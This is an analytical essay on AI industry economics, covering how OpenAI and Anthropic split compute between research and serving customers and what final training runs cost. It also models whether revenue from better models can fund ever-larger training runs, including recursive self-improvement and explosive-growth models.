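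Epoch AI based its estimate for Anthropic in 2025 on reports that the company kept 40 percent of its $4.5 billion revenue after the cost of serving customers, and counted the remaining $2.7 billion as inference spending. In the newest estimate, from *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), less than a third of an $8.9 billion compute bill went to serving customers.

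Increases in spending show what extra money buys better than totals do. OpenAI's compute spending rose by about $9.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, but its spending on R&D compute rose by only about $3 billion. Roughly a third of the extra money went to research and training, and the rest went to running finished models for customers.

Anthropic did almost the opposite. In the first half of 2026, it spent on compute at an annual rate of $17.8 billion, $11 billion more than in 2025, and at least 70 cents of each extra dollar went to R&D. The comparison mixes press reports with a securities filing, so the exact figure may be off. Still, Anthropic's revenue more than tripled in six months while the share of compute that served customers fell. This was possible because Anthropic earned more revenue per dollar of inference. So a surge in demand doesn't have to shrink the share of the budget that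 goes to new models.

### From R&D compute to a final training run

Final runs took only about 10 to 23 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, but none of the three companies publishes what those runs cost, so Epoch AI had to estimate it. For most models the calculation starts with the number of arithmetic operations in the run:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

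Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. For most of the Chinese companies' models, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that peak speed and 25 percent utilisation, a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations needs about 3.4 million chip-hours, which cost $6.7 million at $2 an hour. At 15 percent utilisation, the same run would cost $11.2 million. Denain and Wu did not know the true utilisation or price, so they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values. They then compared each company's R&D spending with the models it released about three months later, because the spending comes before the release.

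Epoch AI had better evidence about the chips used to train GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model of the period, than about the number of operations. It assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 60,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the run would have cost about $346 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million that OpenAI spent on final runs.

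MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one model, its video generator Hailuo 02, which could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12 percent, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 percent. This adjustment lowers the share too much, because it removes Hailuo's final runs but leaves its research costs in the total. A follower might have a higher share than OpenAI because it can learn from the leaders which methods work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern.

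These are also shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Idle chips still cost money when a job fails or pauses for debugging. If final runs achieve 40 percent utilisation and everything else achieves 20 percent, a final run that takes a tenth of the spending performs about 18 percent of the arithmetic.

Companies also use some of their R&D compute for work that adds little to the size of any training run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among the things the public should be able to track. Anthropic estimated that in one week of July 2026, safety work used about 6 percent of its R&D compute and research led by AI systems used about 12 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

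More money can still lead to larger final runs even if they take only a small share of a company's R&D compute. A company that doubles its R&D compute and keeps the same proportions can double its final runs too. It can also enlarge the next run without new chips by giving that run a larger share of the compute it already has. For this reason, Epoch AI thought that training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two even if the total stock of compute grew more slowly. This can't go on for long, because a company that spends 10 percent of its R&D compute on final runs could increase that share at most tenfold, and only by giving up the experiments it uses to decide which model is worth training.

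The money also pays for the experiments. If they find a better training method, the next model improves even when its final run is no larger than the last. So revenue can speed up progress without producing a larger training run, and counting only the cost of final runs underestimates what customers help pay for.

### How customers compete with researchers for chips

In 2026, Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages because server capacity had not kept up with demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars*. When Anthropic capped use during peak hours, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

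The shortage resulted partly from a decision about risk. A developer has to turn customers away if it orders too little capacity in advance, but pays for chips that bring in no revenue if it orders too much. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was "no hedge on earth" against overbuying, and signalled that he would rather lose some customers for a while.

The limits also resulted from how Anthropic used the chips it had. In the first half of 2026, the company spent more than twice as much on R&D compute as on inference. It could have relaxed at least some of the limits by delaying research, but it evidently chose not to move enough chips to do so. Anthropic protected its research even though this meant losing sales and some goodwill. OpenAI's figures for 2025 suggest a different balance, though they don't show whether it had to cancel any research to serve its customers.

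A company that protects research this way keeps its training runs growing through a shortage, but it gives up revenue that would have helped pay for later runs. Customers who leave because of usage limits may not come back, especially if a rival offers them more.

### Moving chips from customers to research

A company can later do research on chips it rented to serve customers, so the split in any one year may understate how much training the money eventually buys. Chips can also switch between the two uses within a single day. Suppose customers need 100,000 chips at the busiest hour but only 60,000 on average. The company must have all 100,000, which leaves an average of 40,000 for research, as long as the research jobs can wait for quiet periods. Anthropic already schedules training around peak hours, according to Axios.

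Much research also involves running models, as serving customers does. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever worked, so the chips spend much of their time running the model. Generating artificial training data and using AI research agents also require running models. Chips suited to serving customers will therefore often suit research too. Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns jobs to different makes of chip across several clouds, which should make it easier to switch chips between the two uses.

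Over a longer period, better hardware can free chips for research. Epoch AI found that total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If customers' use of agents had only tripled in that time, serving them would have taken about two-thirds of its earlier share of the world's chips. Long contracts also help, because a chip that serves customers in its first year can run experiments in its third, once newer chips are serving the customers.

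Some inference compute is unlikely ever to be used for training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, on machines that made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch AI points out that a developer may not control such machines, in which case it cannot reassign them. OpenAI's specialised inference chips will probably keep serving customers too.

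The larger obstacle is demand. While customers would use every chip the company can spare, moving chips to research reduces sales, as Anthropic's usage limits did. If demand drops, researchers can have the chips at once, but the company still owes rent on them and has less revenue to pay it. A company with as much cash as Anthropic could keep training for some time, but one with less would have to cut its research or rent the chips to a competitor.

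## Do larger training runs bring in more revenue?

According to You and Bye, the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic was $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and about $105 billion that August. These figures somewhat overstate the growth, because Anthropic counts cloud sales at full price and its share of the total rose from about 15 percent at the start of 2025 to more than 60 percent.

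Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion by the end of October 2026 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). OpenAI's was about $50 billion that month, for a combined total of roughly $131 billion. Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription fees, so one unusual month can change the figure a lot. Its actual revenue rose 47 percent in the third quarter, after more than doubling in the second. The company warns investors that growth in the run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

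### Better models or more customers

Revenue growth could come from better models or wider adoption. If models stopped improving, growth driven by better models would soon level off, but growth driven by adoption would continue for years, until most of the likely customers had signed up. If combined revenue passed $300 billion a year by August 2027 and progress then stopped, You and Bye suggest, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. If they are right, much of the next few years' revenue would arrive whether or not the next training run was larger.

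The two causes are hard to separate because a better model can start its own wave of adoption. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022. ChatGPT and then GPT-4 took its run rate to $1 billion in 2023, and growth slowed to threefold the next year. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, seem to have started another wave around the time Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in late 2025, perhaps partly because they had become more reliable. Anthropic's run rate more than tripled in the following quarter. This wave could also fade unless later models can do another kind of work, such as large projects or office work outside programming.

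*Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) notes that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. This is not strong evidence that improving models raises revenue, because customers usually move to the newest model even if they would have kept paying for the old one. If a company replaced its only model with a slightly better one at the same price, all its revenue would soon come from the new model, but its total revenue might not change.

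The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Quarterly revenue rose by almost the same factor, about twelve. That looks more like adoption, though some of those customers may have passed $100,000 only because they found more uses for a better model.

Anthropic's uneven growth in 2026 is more informative. Its revenue run rate was $47 billion in May, according to Fortune (2026), and $65 billion at the end of July. It reached only $71 billion by the end of September, then rose by $10 billion in October. Mowshowitz links the slow summer to users disliking several Opus releases and being impressed by OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers respond within months to how a model compares with its rivals. But he also mentions claims that demand is seasonally weak in the third quarter, and Anthropic was short of chips for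 much of the year.

### Each model as a separate business

Dario Amodei argues that an AI company can lose more money every year even though each of its models is profitable. *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* (2026) describes the example he gave in an interview with Stripe co-founder John Collison. In his example, each model earns twice its training cost in the year after training, and each costs ten times as much to train as the last.

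| Year | Revenue from the previous model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | none | $0.1bn | –$0.1bn |
| 2024 | $0.2bn | $1bn | –$0.8bn |
| 2025 | $2bn | $10bn | –$8bn |

If a model cost C to train and earns m times C, and the next model costs g times C, the company's profit for the year is (m – g) × C. With m = 2 and g = 10, it loses eight times what the current model cost. With m still at 2, it becomes profitable when g falls below 2, which Amodei expects to happen if models eventually become too large to scale further. If models stop improving first, the company has paid for one very expensive model that brings in little extra revenue, and then returns to its earlier size.

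The example assumes that revenue rises in proportion to training cost (an elasticity of 1), so ten times the cost brings in ten times the revenue. It also leaves out the cost of serving customers, which for OpenAI was about 57 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, the $100 million model's $200 million in sales would leave only about $86 million, which would not cover its training. Free or cheap competitors could also shorten the period in which a model can earn close to twice its cost.

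### What OpenAI earned while GPT-5 was its main model

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) tests Amodei's argument on GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. OpenAI doesn't report revenue for each model, so the paper estimates the financial results of its whole business over those four months. A March 2026 revision raised the estimate of inference costs and lowered the estimate of marketing costs.

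| OpenAI, August to December 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6 |
| Inference | 4 |
| Staff, excluding research and development | 1 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| Left before research and development | about 0 |

OpenAI had about $2 billion left after paying for inference, or roughly 30 percent of revenue, and its other running costs used up nearly all of that. It also owed Microsoft a share of revenue, reportedly about 20 percent, which would have pushed it into a loss.

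GPT-5's development cost is harder to define, because experiments for one model also help the next. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the four months before its release, when OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development. With a surplus of $2 billion every four months, GPT-5 would have needed ten months to earn that back, even ignoring staff and marketing costs. OpenAI replaced it after four months, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three. The shortfall may be larger, because Sevilla and colleagues assumed that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025, whereas its audited accounts show $19.2 billion. But 40 to 50 percent of the inference served people who paid nothing. Leaving out the cost of serving them raises the four-month surplus to about $4 billion, still less than the development cost.

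The $6 billion also overstates the revenue GPT-5 added, because many subscribers would have kept paying for GPT-4o if OpenAI had released nothing new. But developing GPT-5 gave OpenAI methods and data for later models, and these accounts don't include that benefit.

Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 fit Amodei's account much better. After paying for inference and all non-compute expenses, the company had at least $5.3 billion left from six months of sales, more than the estimated $4.1 billion it spent on R&D compute in all of 2025. So the models it was selling had probably earned back the money spent on compute to develop them, although the company still made an operating loss because of its spending on the next models.

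### How quickly a model loses its share of sales

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, do not wear out, so it loses value only when better or cheaper alternatives appear. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how fast this happens, using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of text. The study followed 62 model versions that were in the top tenth for capability when they appeared, and calculated each version's weekly share of all revenue on the marketplace. Measured from the fourth week, to allow time for early users to adopt it, the median version lost half its share in twelve weeks and about 96 percent in a year.

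A version can lose market share without losing sales if the market grows fast enough. OpenRouter's paid revenue grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so versions still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 percent less in dollars. But OpenRouter grew faster than the AI companies. If the market had grown only as fast as OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, the median version's sales would have fallen by 67 to 78 percent.

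Newer models from rival developers accounted for about four-fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer models accounted for between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers switch between versions from the same company, and price changes accounted for almost none. Versions lost share fastest in programming, with a half-life of nine weeks, compared with 29 weeks in role-play. In translation, they did not lose share during the year. Customers seem to pay for a better model when their work is hard enough to need one.

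Developers can use much of what they learn from one model in the next. When a release puts a developer ahead of its main rivals, the lead shrinks by about 40 to 50 percent a year, far more slowly than the released model loses share. R&D spending therefore produces both a model that soon loses share and knowledge that lasts for several releases. No developer reports how its spending divides between the two.

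Zhang and colleagues apply these rates to the estimated finances of OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. They treat R&D compute as an investment and subtract both the cost of inference and the investment's loss of value from revenue. Both companies show a deficit however the investment is split between versions and lasting knowledge, unless the calculation excludes OpenAI's spending on free users. Both show a surplus at the slower rates that the US government uses for software.

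By mid-2026 the result for Anthropic had probably reversed. Its revenue after inference costs in the first half of 2026 would have covered the about $10 billion it had spent on R&D compute since the start of 2025, even if all that compute had become worthless.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that a single version with a 60 percent margin can repay its development cost only if its annual revenue run rate reaches 2.6 to 3.1 times that cost within about a month of launch. At the 30 percent margin OpenAI had in late 2025, the required run rate doubles. A model that cost $5 billion to develop would then need a run rate of $26 billion to $31 billion, while OpenAI's whole business was bringing in about $17 billion a year.

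These estimates also imply that a developer that stopped improving alone would lose about 87 percent of its share in a year. If all the companies that keep their models private stopped together, each would lose about 41 percent of its share a year to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as long as those kept improving. Adoption could keep the whole market growing during such a freeze, even as the companies that paid for the largest training runs lost share.

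OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. Firms that have tested a model in their own systems and signed long contracts probably switch more slowly. ChatGPT users may switch faster, since OpenAI can change everyone's default model on the day of a release.

### The training budget that would maximise profit

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, ask how much a company should spend on a final training run. They assume that it has no competitors and that each potential customer needs a model of some minimum quality, so a better model attracts more customers and can sell at a higher price. Quality, q, depends on the model's size n and the amount of training data d:

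q = min(a·nᵅ, b·dᵝ)

Here a and b describe how efficient the training methods are, and the exponents α and β are both about 0.3. Taking the smaller of the two terms means a larger model is no better without more data. Since training compute is proportional to n × d, quality is proportional to compute raised to the power of about 0.15.

Whether larger training runs bring in more revenue depends on how much more people will pay for better quality. Hao and Merrill's default case assumes that the highest price a customer would pay rises with the logarithm of quality, and their most generous case assumes that it rises in proportion to quality. With plenty of data, the best training budget grows as hardware gets cheaper. It grows at most in proportion to compute per dollar in the default case, and a little more slowly than the square of compute per dollar in the generous one. If data runs out,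 the best budget shrinks as hardware gets cheaper, because a larger model would learn nothing more and the same training run costs less.

Hao and Merrill calculate that the best budget could grow at most 4.1-fold a year in the default case and 7.6-fold in the generous one. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, so they conclude that companies are spending too much in the default case but not necessarily in the generous one.

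This comparison has two errors. First, the limits are in dollars, but the fivefold growth is in arithmetic operations. A dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, so spending grew only about 3.65-fold a year. Second, the comparison overstates the gains from better algorithms. They cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, which raises quality 1.18-fold in the formula (3 to the power 0.15), but the comparison uses a 1.73-fold increase. With both corrections, the limits fall to about 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold, and actual spending has grown faster than either.

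That does not prove that companies spend too much. The theory assumes a fixed pool of customers, but the real pool has been growing quickly, and a larger market justifies a larger training run. The theory also leaves out rivals, who can take most of a model's share within a year. It does show that compute alone could have a weak effect on revenue. Even in the generous case, price and sales volume each rise at most in proportion to quality, so revenue rises with compute to the power of about 0.3. Ten times the compute would then only double revenue, whereas in Amodei's example revenue rises tenfold.

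### Separating compute from everything else

From the start of 2024 to August 2026, the two companies' annualized revenue rose 50-fold. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it rose about 65-fold over the same period. If compute had caused all the growth in revenue, the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute would be ln 50 ÷ ln 65, or about 0.94. But algorithms also improved about threefold a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute. With both included, effective compute rose roughly 1,100-fold, and the elasticity falls to 0.56. Even this estimate attributes revenue growth from better products and ordinary adoption to compute and algorithms.

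Post-training is the further training that turns a model trained on text into a useful assistant or agent. Developers often release several versions from one large initial run, so a later version can sell better without another such run. Product design also affects revenue. ChatGPT began as a descendant of GPT-3 in a simple chat window, and revenue grew rapidly before GPT-4 arrived.

The effect of price is just as uncertain. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that a 1 percent price cut raises a version's use by about 0.7 to 2 percent. At the low end, an 80 percent cut like the one OpenAI made to GPT‑5.6 Luna would triple use and reduce revenue by about 40 percent. At the high end, use would rise 25-fold and revenue fivefold.

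A larger training run can also raise profit without raising revenue. Epoch AI argues that developers can often trade training compute for inference compute, roughly one for one. A model trained with twice the compute might do the same work with half the inference compute, which frees chips for more customers or more research. This tradeoff usually holds over only a few factors of ten, after which extra training saves very little.

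Zhang and colleagues' results also allow a rough estimate of how much of the benefit goes to one company at the others' expense. In their data, three developers each have about 27 percent of the market, and other models, mostly free or smaller ones, have the remaining 19 percent. The capability of the best models rises by 1.03 standard deviations a year. If this comes entirely from a 15-fold yearly increase in compute and algorithms combined, a 1 percent increase in compute adds about 0.0038 standard deviations. Their estimate of how strongly customers respond to capability, 2.74, then gives two elasticities:

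- One developer adds compute alone: 2.74 × (1 – 0.27) × 0.38 ≈ 0.76
- All three add compute together: 2.74 × 0.19 × 0.38 ≈ 0.20

So a company could have good reason to enlarge its training runs even if the industry as a whole gained little, because about three-quarters of the company's gain comes from its two main rivals. Both figures are for a market of fixed size, though. If better models bring in new customers or new kinds of work, the industry's true elasticity is higher than 0.20. But some of the improvement that this calculation credits to compute and algorithms came from post-training, which by itself would make the true elasticity lower.

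A better estimate would need figures that AI companies have but do not publish: the compute used in each model's initial training and post-training, the earlier model it was built from, its price, and its weekly revenue by customer. These figures alone would not show whether more compute raises revenue, because companies also order more compute when they expect higher sales. Researchers would need cases where compute changed for a reason unrelated to expected sales, such as a late data centre that forced a company to release a smaller model than planned. Such cases are hard to interpret because rivals release models so often. In Zhang and colleagues' data, a leading model faced a comparable new competitor more than once every two weeks.

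A company could avoid most of these problems with an experiment. It would train two models with the same methods but different amounts of compute, then offer each at the same price to a randomly chosen group of customers for a year. If the larger model used four times the compute and its customers spent 30 percent more, the elasticity would be ln 1.3 ÷ ln 4, or about 0.19. The experiment would measure spending by existing customers but miss people who sign up because they have heard that the model is better. To estimate the elasticity for the whole industry, researchers would also need rivals' sales data, which would show how much of the extra revenue was new to the industry.

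## How strong must the loop be to keep itself going?

Whether sales of AI products could keep training compute growing by themselves depends on two numbers. The first is the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute, which estimates so far put at about 0.2 to 0.9. The second is pass-through, the percentage by which spending on new compute rises when revenue rises by 1 percent. The strength of the loop is the two multiplied together, and it must reach 1 for the loop to keep itself going.

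### A model with two equations

Let T be the stock of compute that a company can use for training, and Y its yearly revenue. Suppose that

Y = B × T^e

where e is the elasticity of revenue with respect to compute, and B stands for anything else that raises revenue, such as a better product or a growing habit of using AI. Suppose also that

new compute per year = s × Y^p

where p is pass-through, and s covers everything else that affects how much compute the company adds, including chip prices and investors' mood. Replacing Y with B × T^e gives

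new compute per year = s × B^p × T^(p·e)

A company with 1 percent more compute earns about e percent more revenue, which leads it to add about p·e percent more new compute each year. The loop's strength is p·e. If it is below 1, new compute grows more slowly than the existing stock, so the stock's growth rate falls over time. The growth rate stays constant if p·e is exactly 1 and rises if it is above 1. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that physicists, engineers and economists commonly model feedback loops with equations of this kind, which relate a quantity's growth to its current size.

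Suppose s and B stay fixed, and a company initially adds compute at a pace that, if unchanged, would double its stock of compute in a year.

| Loop strength | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 months | 17 months | 28 months |
| 0.6 | 10 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 1 | 8 months | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 7 months | 6 months |

Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p·e) times as long as the one before. At a loop strength (p·e) of 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that the equation gives infinite compute after five years. In practice the company would run out of chips to buy or customers with money to spend, and the loop strength would fall. A delay between earning money and installing chips also keeps compute finite, although the growth rate still rises.

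If a fixed fraction of the chip stock becomes obsolete every year, a loop below 1 with fixed s and B eventually stops growing, once new chips only replace old ones. A loop above 1 grows only if the stock is already large enough. A company that adds 20 percent to its stock in a year while 25 percent becomes obsolete will shrink, and a loop strength of 1.2 makes the decline speed up. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) find the same condition for capital in a more general model in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*. Reinvestment leads to infinite growth in finite time only if its exponent is above 1 and the system starts above a critical level.

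A larger training run can be profitable even if the loop is too weak to keep itself going. In Dario Amodei's example, a model that costs $100 million to train earns $200 million. If e is 0.6, doubling the training budget raises revenue to about $303 million, so the extra $100 million brings in $103 million before the cost of serving customers. But with a pass-through of 1, the loop strength is only 0.6, and growth would slow unless something else drove it.

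### What a lasting rise in revenue does to compute

If p·e is below 1, the equation for new compute has the solution

T^(1 − p·e) = T₀^(1 − p·e) + (1 − p·e) × s × B^p × t

where T₀ is the stock at the start and t is the time since then. After enough time the starting stock hardly matters, and T is proportional to B^(p/(1 − p·e)). The same exponent applies if chips become obsolete at a steady rate.

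Suppose a better product permanently raises revenue by 5 percent at any given level of compute. With illustrative values of e = 0.6 and p = 0.5, the extra revenue leads to 2.5 percent more compute, which raises revenue by another 1.5 percent, which leads to another 0.75 percent more compute, and so on. Using the exact formula, compute ends up about 3.5 percent higher. With p = 1, the first round adds 5 percent to compute, the next 3 percent and the one after that 1.8 percent, and compute ends up about 13 percent higher. Doubling the pass-through nearly quadruples the result because it increases the spending in each round and makes later rounds shrink more slowly.

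The table gives the final increase in compute from the same 5 percent for other illustrative values.

| Elasticity of revenue (e) | p = 0.25 | p = 0.5 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3% | 2.7% | 6.3% |
| 0.6 | 1.4% | 3.5% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 1.6% | 4.5% | 63% |

How strongly compute raises revenue (e) makes almost no difference when pass-through is 0.25, but a tenfold difference when it is 1. Small errors in either number therefore matter most when the loop's strength is close to 1, and a forecaster who assumes full pass-through needs a much better estimate of e than one who assumes low pass-through.

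The result also depends on whose revenue the model describes. The rough calculation from Zhang and colleagues' data gave an elasticity of 0.76 for one developer that adds compute alone and 0.20 for three that add it together. With full pass-through, a lasting 5 percent rise in revenue would give the single developer 23 percent more compute, but the same rise for all three would give them 6 percent more. The single developer's gain leaves its rivals with less to spend on training, and the 23 percent figure assumes they do not respond.

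### Fast growth with a weak loop

A loop below 1 slows down only if s and B stay fixed, and for AI companies neither has. More people have started using AI, chips have become cheaper and investors have become more generous. Under steady growth, compute grows at the rate

(growth rate of s + p × growth rate of B) ÷ (1 − p·e)

with all growth rates compounded continuously. With e = 0.6 and p = 1, the loop multiplies growth from other sources by 2.5. Compute could keep growing exponentially for years on these terms, and it would slow down only when the other sources did.

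This makes it hard to infer loop strength from past growth. From the start of 2024 to August 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about 4.5-fold a year, while training compute at the frontier grew about fivefold a year. If e is 0.6, compute accounts for a 2.6-fold yearly rise in revenue, and other causes account for a further 1.7-fold rise. If the only change in s was cheaper hardware, which lets a dollar buy 1.37 times as much compute each year, pass-through would have to be about 0.86, for a loop strength of 0.52. But if investors also became willing to fund about 70 percent more compute each year at a given level of revenue, pass-through would be 0.5 and loop strength 0.3. Both sets of numbers fit the same history, but they imply very different outcomes if investors lose interest.

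The growth rate also determines how soon a change in revenue affects compute. If other causes keep compute growing fivefold a year, a 5 percent rise in revenue has half of its eventual effect within about 13 months when p = 1 and about 7 months when p = 0.5. These times exclude the delay between ordering chips and running them.

The effect of a temporary advantage fades as long as the loop strength is below 1. Suppose revenue is 5 percent higher for one year and then a rival catches up. With e = 0.6 and p = 1, compute is about 6 percent higher at the end of that year. Three years later it is less than 1 percent higher, because the extra chips are a small part of a much larger stock. If the loop strength were exactly 1, the gain of about 6 percent would never fade, and above 1 it would grow.

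### When AI also helps with research

Better models bring in more money and help researchers find better algorithms, and these two effects can add up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) work out when the two effects together would make AI progress speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as the number of human researchers. They draw each economic model as a network in which each arrow from one quantity to another has a strength equal to an elasticity. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

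The economic part of their model runs much like the loop described here. Better capabilities raise output, output finances more compute and data, and these raise capabilities. Output can mean a country's GDP or a single AI company's revenue. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

research loop + indirect economic loops + direct economic loops > 1

The research loop consists of AI systems improving the algorithms behind their successors. In the direct economic loops, output pays for experiments and AI researchers, which also improve algorithms. The indirect term covers money spent on training compute and data:

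ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]

Here ε(Y,C) is the elasticity of output with respect to capabilities, and the other two are the elasticities of capabilities with respect to training compute and data. Suppose a 1 percent increase in compute raises capabilities by 0.3 percent, and a 1 percent increase in capabilities raises revenue by 2 percent. Without the data part, the term is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is e in the two-equation model.

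The term contains no p (pass-through) because Cunningham and colleagues assume that compute and data accumulate one-for-one with output, which makes p equal to 1. The assumption comes from the Solow growth model, in which investment is a fixed share of output. Putting pass-through back into their equations multiplies both economic terms by p, so a pass-through of 0.5 would halve them.

AI companies have not invested a fixed share of their revenue, as Anthropic's $50 billion infrastructure plan showed. Cunningham and colleagues recognise that investors largely fund AI companies' budgets, based on their expectations. They suggest that Y could instead stand for the whole budget, including investors' money. But a high value for the economic loop would then not show that revenue funds larger training runs, because investors might respond directly to impressive models even if sales contributed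 nothing.

The result changes even more if Y is GDP. In a survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, more than 5,000 executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8 percent over three years. If compute and algorithms together improve 15-fold a year, this implies an elasticity of output with respect to effective compute of about 0.001, compared with 0.56 for OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. AI companies' revenue can grow this much faster than their customers' output because it is a tiny but growing share of the economy. As that share grows, the elasticity of their revenue has to fall towards that of the whole economy.

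### The research loop alone

Cunningham and colleagues quantify only the research loop. They leave out the economic loops partly for simplicity and partly because they expect them to be slower, and they list estimating the full condition as future work.

They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. They estimate from past models that a 1 percent improvement in algorithms raises the index by 0.065 points. They also estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually improves algorithms by 1 percent, since both have roughly tripled each year. The loop's strength therefore reaches 1 if a 0.065-point gain raises research effort by 1 percent, or about 15 percent per point.

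Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. The researchers think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the benefit per point is rising.

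The 15 percent threshold assumes that research effort has grown at the same rate as algorithms have improved. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this use of historical growth rates the conventional method, and challenges it because research may not divide well among many AI workers running at once. The growth figures are also old, with the estimate for algorithms dating from 2024. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort has recently grown much faster than algorithms have improved, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher than 15 percent.

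Dividing the 9 percent figure by the 15 percent threshold gives the research loop a strength of about 0.6. By the same condition, the economic loops would only have to add 0.4 for progress to accelerate by itself. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing models. If compute makes up the other two-thirds, the direct economic term is about two-thirds the size of the indirect one, p·e. As a rough calculation that ignores data, the two terms add up to about 1.67 × p·e, which reaches 0.4 when p·e is about 0.24.

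If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the top of the range in a survey of technical workers by the AI research organisation METR, the research loop has a strength of about 0.3. The required p·e is then about 0.43. With the illustrative e of 0.6, a pass-through of 0.5 gives a p·e of 0.3, which is enough in the fourfold case but not in the twofold case. Full pass-through gives 0.6, which is enough in both. The answer could therefore depend on the assumption of one-for-one pass-through. The research loop alone was found to be below its threshold, but the combined loops may not be.

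The sum also depends on the assumption that the same capabilities help researchers and attract customers. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI systems become very good at narrow tasks with easily checked results, such as making code run faster, but improve much less at the broader work that most firms would pay for. Research would then accelerate without bringing in much more revenue, and the economic loops would add little.

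### Loops that reinforce one another

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) provide the mathematics for combining these loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* They model an economy with several research sectors, such as software and hardware. In their technological loop, progress or automation in one sector makes research in the others more productive. In their economic loop, higher output finances further research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh diminishing returns, the tendency for each new idea to take more effort than the last.

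Two sectors can sustain growth together even if neither could alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 percent better software speeds up progress in software by 0.7 percent and in hardware by 0.4 percent, and that 1 percent better hardware speeds up progress in hardware by 0.7 percent and in software by 0.4 percent. Neither sector could sustain its growth alone, since 0.7 is below 1. But if both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 percent, and growth accelerates. The general test puts these percentages in a table with one row and one column for each quantity that accumulates. The table's dominant eigenvalue, 1.1 here, replaces p·e and has to exceed 1.

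In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, or infinite growth in the model, within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this if automation spreads quickly enough. Much of the result comes from the starting assumption that AI can do all software research, and the simulation does not estimate when that will happen.

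Their economic loop also differs from the one that AI companies depend on today. It runs through the output of the whole economy, and higher output can finance research no matter who earns it, whereas an AI company receives only what its customers pay. So explosive growth in this model doesn't require AI companies to be profitable, nor does a profitable AI company imply explosive growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, which presents a simpler model, says explosive growth occurs when each dollar spent on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output, which may go to anyone in the economy.

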